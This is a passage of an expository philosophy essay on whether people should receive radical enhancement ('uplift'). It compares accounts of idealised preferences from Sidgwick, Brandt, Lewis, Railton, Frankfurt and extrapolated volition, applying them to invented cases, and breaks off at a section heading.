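# Ideal preferences and the uplift of people to greatly enhanced capabilities

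## Uplift, and the people whose wishes about it are hard to read

Uplift means raising a person's general capacities, such as reasoning, memory, health or emotional range, far beyond what any human now has, whether by a drug, a genetic edit, a brain implant or some other means. Nobody can do this yet. Philosophers have written about it with growing interest since the 1990s, and they disagree about whether uplift would be good for the people who underwent it and about who should decide.

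One proposal is that a person should receive uplift if, and only as far as, they would ideally want it. Their present stated wish is not enough, since it might rest on a mistake or a failure of imagination, but the proposal does not require showing that uplift is good for everybody. Whether it works depends on what "would ideally want" means, and philosophers have several rival accounts. Some deny that such a preference should settle the matter.

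### What counts as uplift

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman capacity as a general capacity, central to a life, that greatly exceeds the most any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as appreciating music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the ability to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feelings to events and other people. A person needs only one posthuman capacity to be posthuman, so someone with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would count.

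Of the three, emotion is the hardest to measure, as Bostrom concedes. More years of vigour are clearly more healthspan, and most people have a fair idea of what a better memory would be. But beyond clear cases, such as lifting someone out of a suicidal depression, people's views about what improves an emotional life depend on what sort of character they admire. Bostrom settles for saying that an emotional enhancement makes a character more excellent, so nobody can identify one without first taking a view about excellence.

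The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of the more ambitious proposals, distinguishes moderate enhancement from radical enhancement, which corresponds to uplift. Moderate enhancement raises a person's important traits and powers "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", as Russell Blackford (2021) quotes him in *Destiny and Desire*. Radical enhancement raises them far beyond what is now possible. Agar's benchmarks for the present limit are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of his examples of radical enhancement: running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more accurately than anyone can now. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but in *Letter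 from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* he calls radical enhancement irrational for the vast majority of people because it threatens their identities.

Agar's category is wider than uplift, since it includes single abilities like sprinting, and its boundary is vague. Blackford doubts that anyone could say for certain whether a drug-assisted hundred metres in 9.2 seconds would be moderate or radical, though running like a cheetah would clearly be radical. The classification also depends on what is measured. Calment lived to 122 but, as Bostrom notes, had lost much of her vigour long before then. Someone who stayed in full health until 120 and then died would have a posthuman healthspan by Bostrom's definition, despite dying younger than Calment.

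A person could also move from moderate to great enhancement in small steps. Bostrom imagines someone whose bad knee heals and whose mind grows clearer, and who gives up four hours of television a day for a jazz band and a first novel. These changes are all within the human range. Much later, the same person has invented new forms of art, celebrates a 170th birthday, and talks with friends in a language that can express thoughts no unaided human could have. It would be hard to say when the enhancement stopped being moderate, and a person might agree to every step without ever considering the end result.

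### Actual, informed and idealised preferences

In his essay *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagines a woman who wants a gin and tonic and picks up a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. He thought it very odd to say that she has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that she only thinks she has one. He granted that drinking it would be rational given her false belief, and that her wish for gin would explain why she did it.

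Her actual preference, given the knowledge and abilities she has now, is to drink what is in the glass. Her informed preference, the one she would have if she had all the relevant information, is to put the glass down. The economist John Harsanyi draws this distinction between actual and informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. In this case the correction requires a single fact, which a bystander can supply in a few words, and it doesn't change what she cares about, since she still wants gin.

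An idealised preference is what a person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge, better reasoning, a fuller imagination or more coherence among their aims. An informed preference is the simplest kind, since only the person's knowledge is improved. Suppose the woman puts down the petrol and thinks about the evening. She pictures the next morning in detail, remembers an early shift that matters to her, and finds that she no longer wants gin either. Williams allowed for changes like this. He held that deliberation can show someone how to fit several aims together, or which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, and that imagining an outcome more concretely can remove a desire or create one.

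An idealisation procedure is a particular set of improvements made in a particular order. A bystander can check a claim about the woman's informed preference by smelling the glass. It is harder to check a claim about what she would want if she thought much better, and the more the procedure improves her, the less we can infer about the result from her present wishes.

Even actual preferences can be hard to establish when the offer is unfamiliar. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Asked later whether reaching that age would be worth it if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes, despite the added burdens. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question by expressing a culturally approved attitude towards death, but treated the second as a real choice. Respondents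 may also have pictured a healthier old age the second time, since they were asked to answer the first question by their own expectations of being old, while the second described habits that suggest good health. On either explanation, a simple "no" to a question about a very long life is weak evidence of what the speaker wants.

### Four groups who cannot easily choose

Some adults have never had the capacity to weigh an offer of uplift. A person with a profound intellectual disability, for example, may never have had the concepts needed to compare two possible futures. Such a person has no earlier opinion to consult, so others must rely on what the person enjoys, dislikes and turns towards.

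People who have lost the capacity, through dementia or a brain injury for example, leave more evidence. Relatives may remember their earlier opinions, but those opinions date from a different condition and may clash with what the person seems to want now. Relatives can also be wrong. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up to live the rest in excellent health. Of these patients, 40.8% would give up none, and 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. The patients' surrogates, who answered on their behalf, thought they would give up significantly more. The researchers could catch this error because the patients could still answer for themselves, which people who have lost the capacity can't do.

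Children differ because most of them will acquire the capacity to decide if others wait. Waiting also has a drawback, since the adult who decides will have values formed by a life without uplift. Bostrom points out that growing up is already a radical change. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than an infant but has lost a few, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent. Nobody asks the infant's permission for this change, and few people think it a misfortune.

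The wishes of capable adults are also hard to read when they cannot picture what is on offer, and with uplift nobody can, including enthusiasts. Bostrom compares such adults to children who cannot see why grown-ups make so much fuss about romantic love. His earlier essay *Transhumanist Values* (2003) uses the example of chimpanzees, which lack the intelligence to understand human ambitions, philosophies or relationships. The comparison with children is more hopeful, because they will be able to judge romantic love in a few years and chimpanzees never will.

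No one can remove the ignorance in either comparison by stating a fact, as a bystander can with the petrol. Capable adults also misjudge conditions much closer to their own. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

### Ines and Tomas

Two invented people illustrate these difficulties. Ines is a capable and contented adult who declines an offer of uplift, although nearly everyone who has had it is glad they did.

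The others' gladness is some evidence that uplift is worth having. Bostrom argues that people who have a capacity to a high degree are generally better judges of its value than people who lack it, and on that view Ines is poorly placed to turn the offer down. But he acknowledges that gifted musicians may want more musical ability because they were keen on music from the start, in which case their eagerness tells others little about what the ability is worth. Something similar could be true of the people who accepted uplift, if it mostly attracted those it would suit. Although Bostrom advocates uplift, he claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. He allows that a firm and well-considered desire not to change might make it bad for someone who has that desire, which leaves Ines's case open.

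Ines's friends may feel that at some level she must want uplift. Williams described a similar case, in which a man persistently denies any interest in his health but others still say he has reason to take his medicine. They may be assuming that underneath he wants to be well, and Williams remarked that people are seldom in a position to know that no such motive is there. That is a reason to be cautious about taking Ines's refusal as final, but being unable to rule out a hidden wish does not show that she has one.

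Tomas, also invented, is an adult who has no words in speech, signs or writing, and has never had the language to weigh an offer of uplift. He shows likes and dislikes, but he has never accepted or refused uplift, or held a view from which others could work out his answer. Giving him ordinary speech and understanding would be an enormous change, but uplift would go further. Ordinary speech and understanding would still fall within the present human range, which is Agar's measure. In Blackford's usage, giving him these would be therapy, because Blackford reserves "enhancement" for raising capacities that are not impaired.

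### Three questions about each of them

Arguments about people like Ines and Tomas often fail to distinguish between what would be good for the person, what the person would ideally want, and what others are permitted to do to them.

Some philosophers define a person's good as what the person would ideally want. Peter Railton, whom Loeb (1995) quotes, holds that someone's good consists in "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. David Lewis has a similar theory, which Bostrom describes in *Transhumanist Values*. On his theory, something is a value for a person exactly when that person would want to want it if they were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On such theories, Ines's good cannot differ from what she would ideally want, though she may well be mistaken about what it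 is. Someone who believes that knowledge and health are good for people whatever they would want has to ask separately what is good for Ines and what she would ideally want, and may get different answers.

A person might also decline a benefit for someone else's sake. Bostrom allows for this when he says that someone could have moral reasons not to become posthuman even if the change would be good for them.

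What others may do is a separate question. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* suggests that some posthuman values may already be ours, although we lack the faculties to appreciate them. It also holds that people should have the right to choose which enhancements to use, if any, and accepts that some prefer to stay as they are. These views are consistent, just as a surgeon can be certain that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it after she has refused. But "leave the choice to him" gives no guidance in Tomas's case, because whether other people provide uplift or withhold it, they will be deciding for him.

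Uplift is the hard case for idealisation because the improved self we would consult has already received part of the uplift. Railton's version of that self has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*). The woman with the glass needed only to hear the word "petrol", but Tomas would need much of the uplift before anyone could ask him whether he wanted it.

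## Competing accounts of what a person would ideally want

Most philosophers who have tried to define idealised preferences had ordinary choices in mind, such as what to drink, which career to follow or whether to give in to a craving. Their accounts usually agree about those choices but disagree about uplift, because whether a person would ideally want greatly enhanced powers depends on details that hardly matter in ordinary choices.

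### What an account has to specify

Any account of what a person would ideally want has four parts. The first is who improves, which could be the person alone, a group of similar people, or nobody. The second is what improves, such as knowledge, imagination, reasoning or self-control. The third is the steps of the improvement, since a person could learn every fact at once or one at a time over many years. The fourth is the question put to the improved self, which could be what it wants for itself or what it wants for the person it came from.

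A woman who is about to drink petrol because she thinks it is gin needs to learn only one fact. Once she knows it, what she wants for herself is the same as what she wants for the woman who was about to drink, since they have the same body, tastes and plans. An uplifted person may have much less in common with the person they came from, so what they want for themselves could differ from what they want for that person.

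### Knowing and picturing the consequences

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what that person would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully imagined what those consequences would be like. Imagining the consequences adds something to foreseeing them, because a smoker may know the figures for lung disease and still have only a faint idea of what it is like to be out of breath all day.

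The word "now" in Sidgwick's formula means that the person judges each possible future by their present desires, as altered by foreseeing those futures. Desires they would acquire later count only as consequences to foresee. Sidgwick did not adopt the formula, because it described a person's good purely in terms of what they would in fact desire, and he thought the ordinary idea of one's good also included a demand of reason that one ought to pursue it.

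In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt described the steps in more detail. He called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at moments when they bear on the desire. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change the person's desires, so he ruled out praise, reward, the influence of anyone's prestige, and coaxing by a therapist towards a healthy answer.

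Brandt thought that many desires and aversions come from generalising from an untypical example. For instance, a man might dread dogs because one bit him when he was four. He knows that most dogs are harmless, but he seldom thinks of it when one comes near. If he brought it vividly to mind each time, the dread would probably weaken. Brandt also pointed to the outsized desire for money or affection that an early shortage can leave behind. But he accepted that some desires might persist despite any number of reminders. If the man's dread never faded, Brandt would have to count it as rational.

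Brandt also requires less information than Sidgwick and Railton, who appeal to perfect or full information, while he requires knowledge only of established facts (Murphy 1999). An ordinary person could therefore carry out much of Brandt's procedure. Someone considering uplift could study the medical records and read uplifted people's reports, but could not learn from these what an uplifted mind enjoys if nobody can describe it in words an ordinary mind can follow.

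David Lewis's account gives imagination the largest role. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) roughly defines values as exactly the things we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. This leaves open what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing we can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Lewis takes valuing to be wanting to want, a view Bostrom adopted from him, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. "We" covers, roughly, the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so the reactions of people with very different dispositions would show little about what is a value for the speaker.

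Lewis used desires about desires because vivid acquaintance with something can produce a craving for it. He describes a thoughtful addict who desires his daze and hates himself for desiring it. Full acquaintance with the daze would not remove the desire, and might well strengthen it. But the addict still would not want to have that desire, so on Lewis's account the daze is not a value for him. The same test could apply to uplift if living with the new powers makes people want to keep them regardless of their worth.

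Lewis's account makes value depend on what people happen to be like. He denies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it.

### Why the improved self should not choose for itself

Sidgwick and Brandt both treat the improved person's own desires as the standard for what the person would ideally want. This works well enough while the improvement is small, but theorists have found reasons to keep enlarging it.

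Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how theories of what is good for people come to rely on an improved self with abilities and memories that the original person never had. The simplest theory is that something is good for people if they desire it. Someone who desires a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects is a counterexample, so the theorist adds information about the drug. People can receive information without understanding it, so the theorist adds the capacity to understand. Someone choosing between two films also needs to know how each would affect them, and only a person who has experienced the films could know that. So the theorist gives the improved self experience of every life open to the original person, and makes it good at choosing means to its ends.

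A person's fully informed counterpart may also want things that are of no use to the original person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose counterpart has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving complicated theorems. The counterpart would like to tackle a difficult mathematical question, but that has little bearing on what would make a good life for the labourer, who lacks the training that makes the question appealing.

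Conversely, the improved self can lack a want that the original person ought to have. Railton observes that someone who already has complete information presumably does not want any more for himself, but that it may still be true that his less informed original should want to know more.

Both problems arise with uplift. Suppose we give Ines, the contented adult who declines it, unlimited powers of thought and ask what she wants for herself. She will not want to acquire the uplift on offer, because she already has everything it could give her. She may instead want to pursue some activity the ordinary Ines has never heard of. If we treated these answers as advice, we would conclude from the first that Ines should refuse uplift, which is absurd, and we could not use the second. We could ask the improved Ines whether she wants to keep her powers, and she would probably say yes, but people often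 want to keep things they would have had no reason to seek.

### Railton's adviser

To solve this problem, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of the laws of nature and of A's own body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. The result is A-plus. Railton then asks what A-plus would want his ordinary self to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A-plus now wants. On this account, x is good for A if and only if A-plus would want A to want x.

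His example is Lonnie, a miserable traveller in a foreign country who craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he hopes it will settle his stomach. He is in fact dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear liquid would soon help, and would ease the homesickness too, but that Lonnie would find it distasteful. He might therefore come to want clear liquids to be what he would want if he took Lonnie's place. Clear liquid is what is good for Lonnie, even though he desires milk.

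The adviser avoids both mistakes that come from asking the improved self what it wants for itself. Lonnie-Plus needs no further information about dehydration, but he can see that Lonnie does. If Lonnie-Plus had also become a mathematician, he would not recommend mathematics to Lonnie as a remedy for an upset stomach. Lonnie's tastes and his ability to acquire new ones still count, because they are among the facts the adviser has to consider, but they do not determine his advice on their own. This will be important in Ines's case.

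Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make clear liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus favours the liquids because he sees those facts, and his favouring them is not what makes them good, though the short formula could give that impression. Railton compares this to the decay of a uranium sample. An ideally informed person would assign the correct probability to a certain rate of decay, but the laws of physics, not the person's judgement, make that probability correct. He also suggests that a good enough general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could make A-plus unnecessary. Applied to uplift, this would mean that people could in principle work out what is good for Ines from facts about her, without first producing an improved Ines to consult.

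People can also learn what is good for them without a theory. In Railton's story, Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys a bottle of 7-Up because the name is familiar, drinks several more, and feels much better by morning. After a few such trips he comes to want clear liquids whenever he feels ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help. Railton thinks such learning is common and gives some support to the ordinary view that people usually judge their own interests better than others do. But he expects it to work less well where the good or bad results are slow to appear, or where a choice calls for esoteric knowledge. Ines cannot sample uplift as Lonnie samples 7-Up, so she has not been able to learn about it by trial and error. This weakens the usual presumption that she knows best, though anyone else who has not had uplift is in the same position.

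Railton notes that A-plus, the adviser, may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A. The information and powers we give him to discover A's interests may disturb what we want to observe. Surveys have a milder version of this problem, since asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. Railton concludes that we need a theory of these disturbances and should be cautious until we have one, but he does not think they justify scepticism about a person's interests. Uplift would presumably cause the greatest disturbance.

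The account also leaves open what standard A-plus should use in moving from his own wishes to wishes for A. Shemmer compares A-plus to a man who would like his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. That wish serves the man's own goals and is not evidence of what is good for the neighbour. If A-plus wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we should conclude that he was being perverse, not that hard work was good for A.

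The definition becomes circular if we repair it by requiring A-plus to be benevolent, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their good, which is what we wanted to define. Shemmer finds a similar circularity in the suggestion that A-plus should want A to have whatever A-plus wants for himself, minus the things A would not enjoy. For example, A-plus might leave out fine wine because A's palate would get too little from it to justify the price. This sensible judgement relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory was supposed to explain.

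Shemmer therefore proposes limits that do not mention A's good. The advice must be reasonable, and someone A has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see the justification for accepting it. He imagines an adviser who has had a religious conversion that the adviser's information permitted but did not require. The adviser now wants A to convert too, but it might be unreasonable for A to do so merely because the adviser wants it. An improved Ines who had fallen in love with her new powers could be in the same position as the adviser. Shemmer thinks a version of Railton's theory built on these limits is coherent, but argues that what it picks out does not match our ordinary idea of a person's good.

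### Accounts that rely on the person's own standards

Railton's adviser can recommend something that the person being advised dislikes and would still dislike after hearing the reasons. Some other accounts give more authority to what the person already endorses.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. He meant the distinction to explain what it is to be a person and to have free will, not to provide a theory of anyone's good. But it suggests a modest account of what someone would ideally want, namely whatever they both want and approve of wanting.

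Frankfurt gave special importance to wanting a particular desire to move one to act. He imagined a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so that he can understand them better, but does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug. For Frankfurt, wanting to have a desire is not enough to show that a person endorses it. Ines might similarly be curious what it is like to long for uplift without wanting the longing to determine what she does.

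People can have second-order desires without becoming smarter or better informed, so this approach avoids the problems that come with a transformed adviser, but it doesn't correct mistakes. The woman who doesn't know her glass contains petrol may wholeheartedly approve of her wish to drink what is in it, and a theory that relied on her approval alone would count that wish among her ideal preferences.

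Extrapolated volition combines improvements in knowledge with the person's own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it while asking what a very advanced AI should be built to pursue, but it can also apply to one person without any AI. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped create, lists the main directions in which to extrapolate: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-understanding, with some increase in self-control.

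The entry illustrates added knowledge with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew. In the example of further argument, a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations might persuade someone who wanted revenge on a rival family to give it up. The entry also imagines a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting out of goodness of heart. If this person could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind.

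The extrapolation has to use standards the person would endorse for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes minds. A pattern of spinning shapes might change someone's opinion by acting on their brain, but that would not be an improvement. The extrapolation also starts from the person as they are at a particular moment. Arbital presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, which is a wider matter than one person's good, and says that a pill that made someone want to kill people would not make killing right. By the same reasoning, if uplift made Ines love uplift, that alone would not show that her present volition favoured it.

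In 2004, Yudkowsky described three things that make an extrapolation of what a person would want harder to rely on. Distance is how far the result lies from what the person can now understand. At a short distance, they would readily agree with it once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and much argument to make sense of it, and at a long distance their present self would find it incomprehensible. Spread is how hard it is to predict which of several ways the extrapolation will come out. Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a person who will wish for a chicken sandwich if given cheese, and for a cheese sandwich if given chicken.

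Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses a related problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but the entry suggests several ways to help. One could offer all three toppings together and see which the person picks, give them the topping they would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. One could also work out what they would ask for if they learned that their preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with how this was explained to them, the entry recommends returning to one of the simpler methods. It rules out giving pepperoni to a vegetarian, even if pepperoni would taste best to them. Ines might likewise rule out a life that she would enjoy but does not approve of.

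A more recent proposal, the trusteeship view, gives the unimproved person a larger role. It starts from the worry that improving someone could produce several ideal selves, all fully informed and consistent, who recommend different lives. On this view, the self that counts is the one the person would choose to be if they could survey them all, and the person should do what that self would want them to do. The chosen self acts as a trustee, using judgement to look after the person's interests rather than simply following instructions.

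There are other ways to deal with several ideal selves. We could give authority to the one most like the present person, but we imagined improving that person because they might be badly mistaken. We could also imagine the ideal selves voting. Even if a suitable voting rule existed, an actual person might not care that a hypothetical committee had chosen some career for them. A trustee they chose themselves is more likely to recommend something they could care about.

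On this view, the final choice belongs to the person whose ignorance and confusion made the improvements necessary. That may seem strange, but this person chooses only among selves who already have full information and consistent aims, none of whom would recommend the petrol. These selves are equally well informed, so more information would not settle the choice, and it is not obvious who else should make it. The survey is hypothetical, since nobody could hold all of these possible selves in mind, so anyone applying the view to an actual person has to estimate what that person would choose.

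### How the accounts apply to Ines

We need to know more about Ines's refusal to see where the accounts disagree about her. Suppose she refuses partly because she believes that uplifted people lose touch with their old friends, although established evidence shows that most do not. Her other reason is that she admires people who are content with what they have and wants to be one of them. She took this ideal from her mother, who made a virtue of contentment after giving up a career she loved. Nobody alive knows this history. If Ines came to understand it fully, she would give up the ideal, though it would take her years to accept the truth.

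Suppose also that Ines cannot picture what an uplifted mind enjoys. If she could picture it completely, she would want it more than anything that conflicted with it. But as long as she held to her ideal of contentment, she would also wish she did not want it. Suppose too that her constitution is like that of people who have done well after uplift. The accounts then give the following results.

| Account | Who changes | In what respects | By what steps | Question for the improved self | Result for Ines |
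|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's foresight | Ines | Foresight and imagination | She pictures every available future | What do you now want? | Accept |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Ines | Grasp of established facts | Repeated, vivid reminders | Which of your desires remain? | Decline |
| Lewis's desire to desire | Ines and people disposed like her | Imagination | The fullest acquaintance with uplifted life | Do you want to want it? | Decline |
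| Railton's adviser | Ines | All facts, with unlimited thought and imagination | No fixed order | What would you want to want in Ines's place? | Probably accept |
| Frankfurt's second-order desires | Nobody | None | Ordinary reflection | Which desires do you want to act on? | Decline |
| Extrapolated volition | An imagined Ines | Knowledge, arguments considered, self-knowledge, some self-control | Changes that the present Ines would endorse as valid | What do you want, starting from who Ines is now? | Decline at short distance, accept at medium |
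| Trusteeship | Several ideal versions of Ines | Information and consistency | The actual Ines would choose among them | What do you want Ines to do? | Depends on whom she would choose |

Sidgwick and Lewis both have Ines imagine the uplifted life completely, and in both cases she ends up wanting it. Sidgwick's formula counts that desire itself. Her ideal of contentment matters only as a weaker, competing desire, so the formula would support accepting the uplift. Lewis instead asks whether she wants to have the desire, and her ideal leads her to answer no, which would support refusing.

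Brandt and Railton differ over how much information the idealized person has. Brandt's procedure would remove Ines's fear of losing her friends, because the evidence against it is established, but it would leave her ideal of contentment alone, because nobody knows where the ideal came from. Railton's adviser has full knowledge of her history, and so is free of the ideal. The adviser would still consider that the actual Ines would be uneasy about her new desires for some time, just as Lonnie-Plus takes account of Lonnie's distaste for clear liquids. This unease is a drawback that might lead the adviser to recommend going slowly, but for someone with Ines's constitution it would probably not be enough to make refusal the better choice.

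If someone found Ines's mother's diary, the story behind the ideal would become an established fact, and Brandt's procedure might then lead Ines to accept the uplift. Neither her character nor the uplift would have changed, so it is odd that what she would rationally want should depend on whether a diary turned up. However, she could mostly carry out Brandt's test herself, whereas nobody could give her the complete information that Railton requires.

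Frankfurt's distinction gives the same answer as Brandt's and Lewis's accounts only because of the reasons we have given Ines. Suppose instead that she had no ideal of contentment and refused only because she feared losing her friends. Brandt's reminders would remove the fear. Full acquaintance with uplifted life would also show her that her friendships would last, so she would have no objection to wanting that life. Both accounts would then favour accepting uplift. By Frankfurt's test, she could still refuse and fully approve of her refusal, even though her reason was false.

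For extrapolated volition, the result depends on how far we extrapolate. Someone could correct Ines's belief about friends in an afternoon, and she would still decline. Understanding her ideal of contentment is more like the green shoes case, except that no one can hand her a printout, and she would need years of reflection before the explanation made sense to her. The answer "accept" therefore lies at a medium distance. Yudkowsky's measures show how much we would be relying on a prediction, but they do not supply a cut-off, so whether to respect Ines's refusal depends on whether one thinks medium-distance results should count.

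The trusteeship view matters most if self-knowledge could change Ines in more than one way. Perhaps one ideal Ines would give up the ideal of contentment on learning about her mother, and another would keep it for better reasons of her own, though both would know all the facts. The actual Ines would probably prefer the one who remained content, although she might be surprised to find that she wanted to be the other. If nobody can predict which ideal Ines would emerge, this is a case of what Yudkowsky calls spread. Railton allows that several sets of wants might appeal equally to A-plus, in which case accepting and refusing could be equally good for Ines.

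The result for Sidgwick also assumes that Ines could picture the uplifted life completely, which her present mind probably cannot do. If she imagines only as much as she is able to, her picture will lack detail and she may well keep declining. We could enlarge her imagination to suit the task, but then we would be consulting a partly uplifted Ines and would have to ask what she wants for the ordinary one, which is a different question from Sidgwick's.

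## The case for following idealised preferences

Ines refuses uplift partly because of a false belief about friendship, and she cannot picture what she is refusing. If others go by what she says, the outcome will depend on a mistake that she would disown if she knew better. If a guardian such as her brother decides instead, he may know more than she does, but his idea of a good life replaces hers. Following her idealised preferences is meant to avoid both problems by correcting her ignorance while still judging the result by what she cares about.

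People often try to follow their own idealised preferences. Someone thinking of becoming a nurse talks to nurses to find out what they would want if they knew what nurses know. People don't usually feel that such advice interferes with their choice, because it helps them get what matters to them.

Corrections of this kind can also count against uplift. Suppose Ines's neighbour wants uplift because he believes it will win back his former wife, who in fact dislikes uplifted people. His idealised preference is probably to decline. If others followed his present wish, or assumed that more capacity is always better, he would go through an enormous change without getting what he wanted from it.

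### Bostrom's argument from Lewis

One might object that nobody can idealise their way to the goods of an uplifted life, because those goods are foreign to us, and anyone who recommends them is asking us to trade our values for someone else's. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom answers with an argument that starts from Lewis's theory and has six steps:

1. Something is a value for a person if and only if they would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking about it.
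2. Whether they would want to want it under those conditions depends on the dispositions they have now.
3. A person can have such a disposition without ever having been in those conditions. So something can be a value for people who do not want it and do not even want to want it.
4. Present humans lack the faculties to become fully acquainted with some goods of posthuman life, or to think about them as clearly as possible.
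5. Some of those goods may be things that people would want to want if they could do both.
6. So some posthuman goods may already be among people's values, and pursuing them need not mean giving up the values they have.

A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. Sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble although it has never touched water, and Ines might similarly be disposed to love a kind of music that humans cannot follow. Bostrom concludes that someone can favour exploring posthuman life without preferring posthumans to humans. They may be helping humans to realise their own ideals, some of which may be unattainable with present human biology.

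The conclusion is only that some posthuman goods *may* be among our values, because the fifth step is only that people may want to want them. Lewis's theory explains how that could be true but gives no evidence that it is. It is false for Ines, who would wish that she did not want uplifted life even if she were fully acquainted with it.

### Two theses about becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom tries to make the possibility more believable by defending two theses. The first is that some posthuman modes of being would be very good, where a mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life. He accepts that others would be wretched, as some human ones are. The second is that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. By this he means that for most people now alive, there is at least one posthuman mode of being that it could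 be good for them to enter. He sets aside cost, medical risk and the effects on society, so someone could accept both theses and still sensibly decline a particular offer to become posthuman.

Bostrom's story of gradual change supports the theses because each stage looks like an improvement by standards the person already had. Early on, the person hears layers of structure in music they had never noticed, and is astonished at how many of their beliefs they have never examined. They still find gossip magazines funny but get more out of Proust. At 170, they play a new kind of game that mixes dance, humour and art, and they work to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Most readers already care about play and kindness, so even this later life is not wholly foreign. Beyond that point, Bostrom admits, we become less able to imagine posthuman life.

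He says that the early changes improve the person's life "by any reasonable criteria". But in one of them, the person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends who discuss more important things. Ines fears exactly this change and would count it as a loss.

Becoming posthuman might be bad for a particular person even if a posthuman life would be good, and Bostrom considers three reasons why. The first concerns personal identity. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards, but to become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, and might cease to exist. Bostrom replies that uplift need not involve such losses. He thinks a person would most clearly survive it if the change added capacities without sacrificing old ones and happened gradually, in steps the person freely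 and competently chose. It would also help if the person could still use their old capacities from time to time, kept their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and saw the change as part of their life story. A change that missed some of these conditions might still preserve identity well enough. Bostrom sees no reason to hold technological change to a stricter standard than migration or religious conversion.

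The philosopher Walter Glannon has argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not connect its distant parts. Bostrom answers that some projects would take centuries and that a better memory could help connect those parts. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults do not remember being small and small children do not plan decades ahead. This is a good answer to Glannon but less reassuring for Ines, because a small child has few settled projects to lose.

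The second reason is a commitment that uplift would break. Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against one of her central wishes, and one of these is that he not become posthuman. Uplift might then be bad for him on the whole, even though he would understand more and stay healthy for longer. Bostrom considers this a special case. Greater capacities would help people complete most of their projects, and people could still keep many of their promises to each other.

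The third reason is that a creature's good may depend on its way of life. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, and what is good for humans may likewise depend on living a human life. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because a clover needs water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas people have interests that depend partly on what they care about. A person's present way of life also doesn't always give them a reason to keep it. For example, someone who needs sleep has a reason to sleep, but no reason to avoid becoming a person who can do without it.

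Some interests may instead give a person reason not to change in ways that would end the interest. Bostrom grants that some individuals have such interests. Ines's ideal of contentment could be one, since a person who admires being satisfied with what she has may think it a loss to stop admiring it. But the competing accounts still disagree about whether her ideal would survive idealisation.

### From "may be" to "are"

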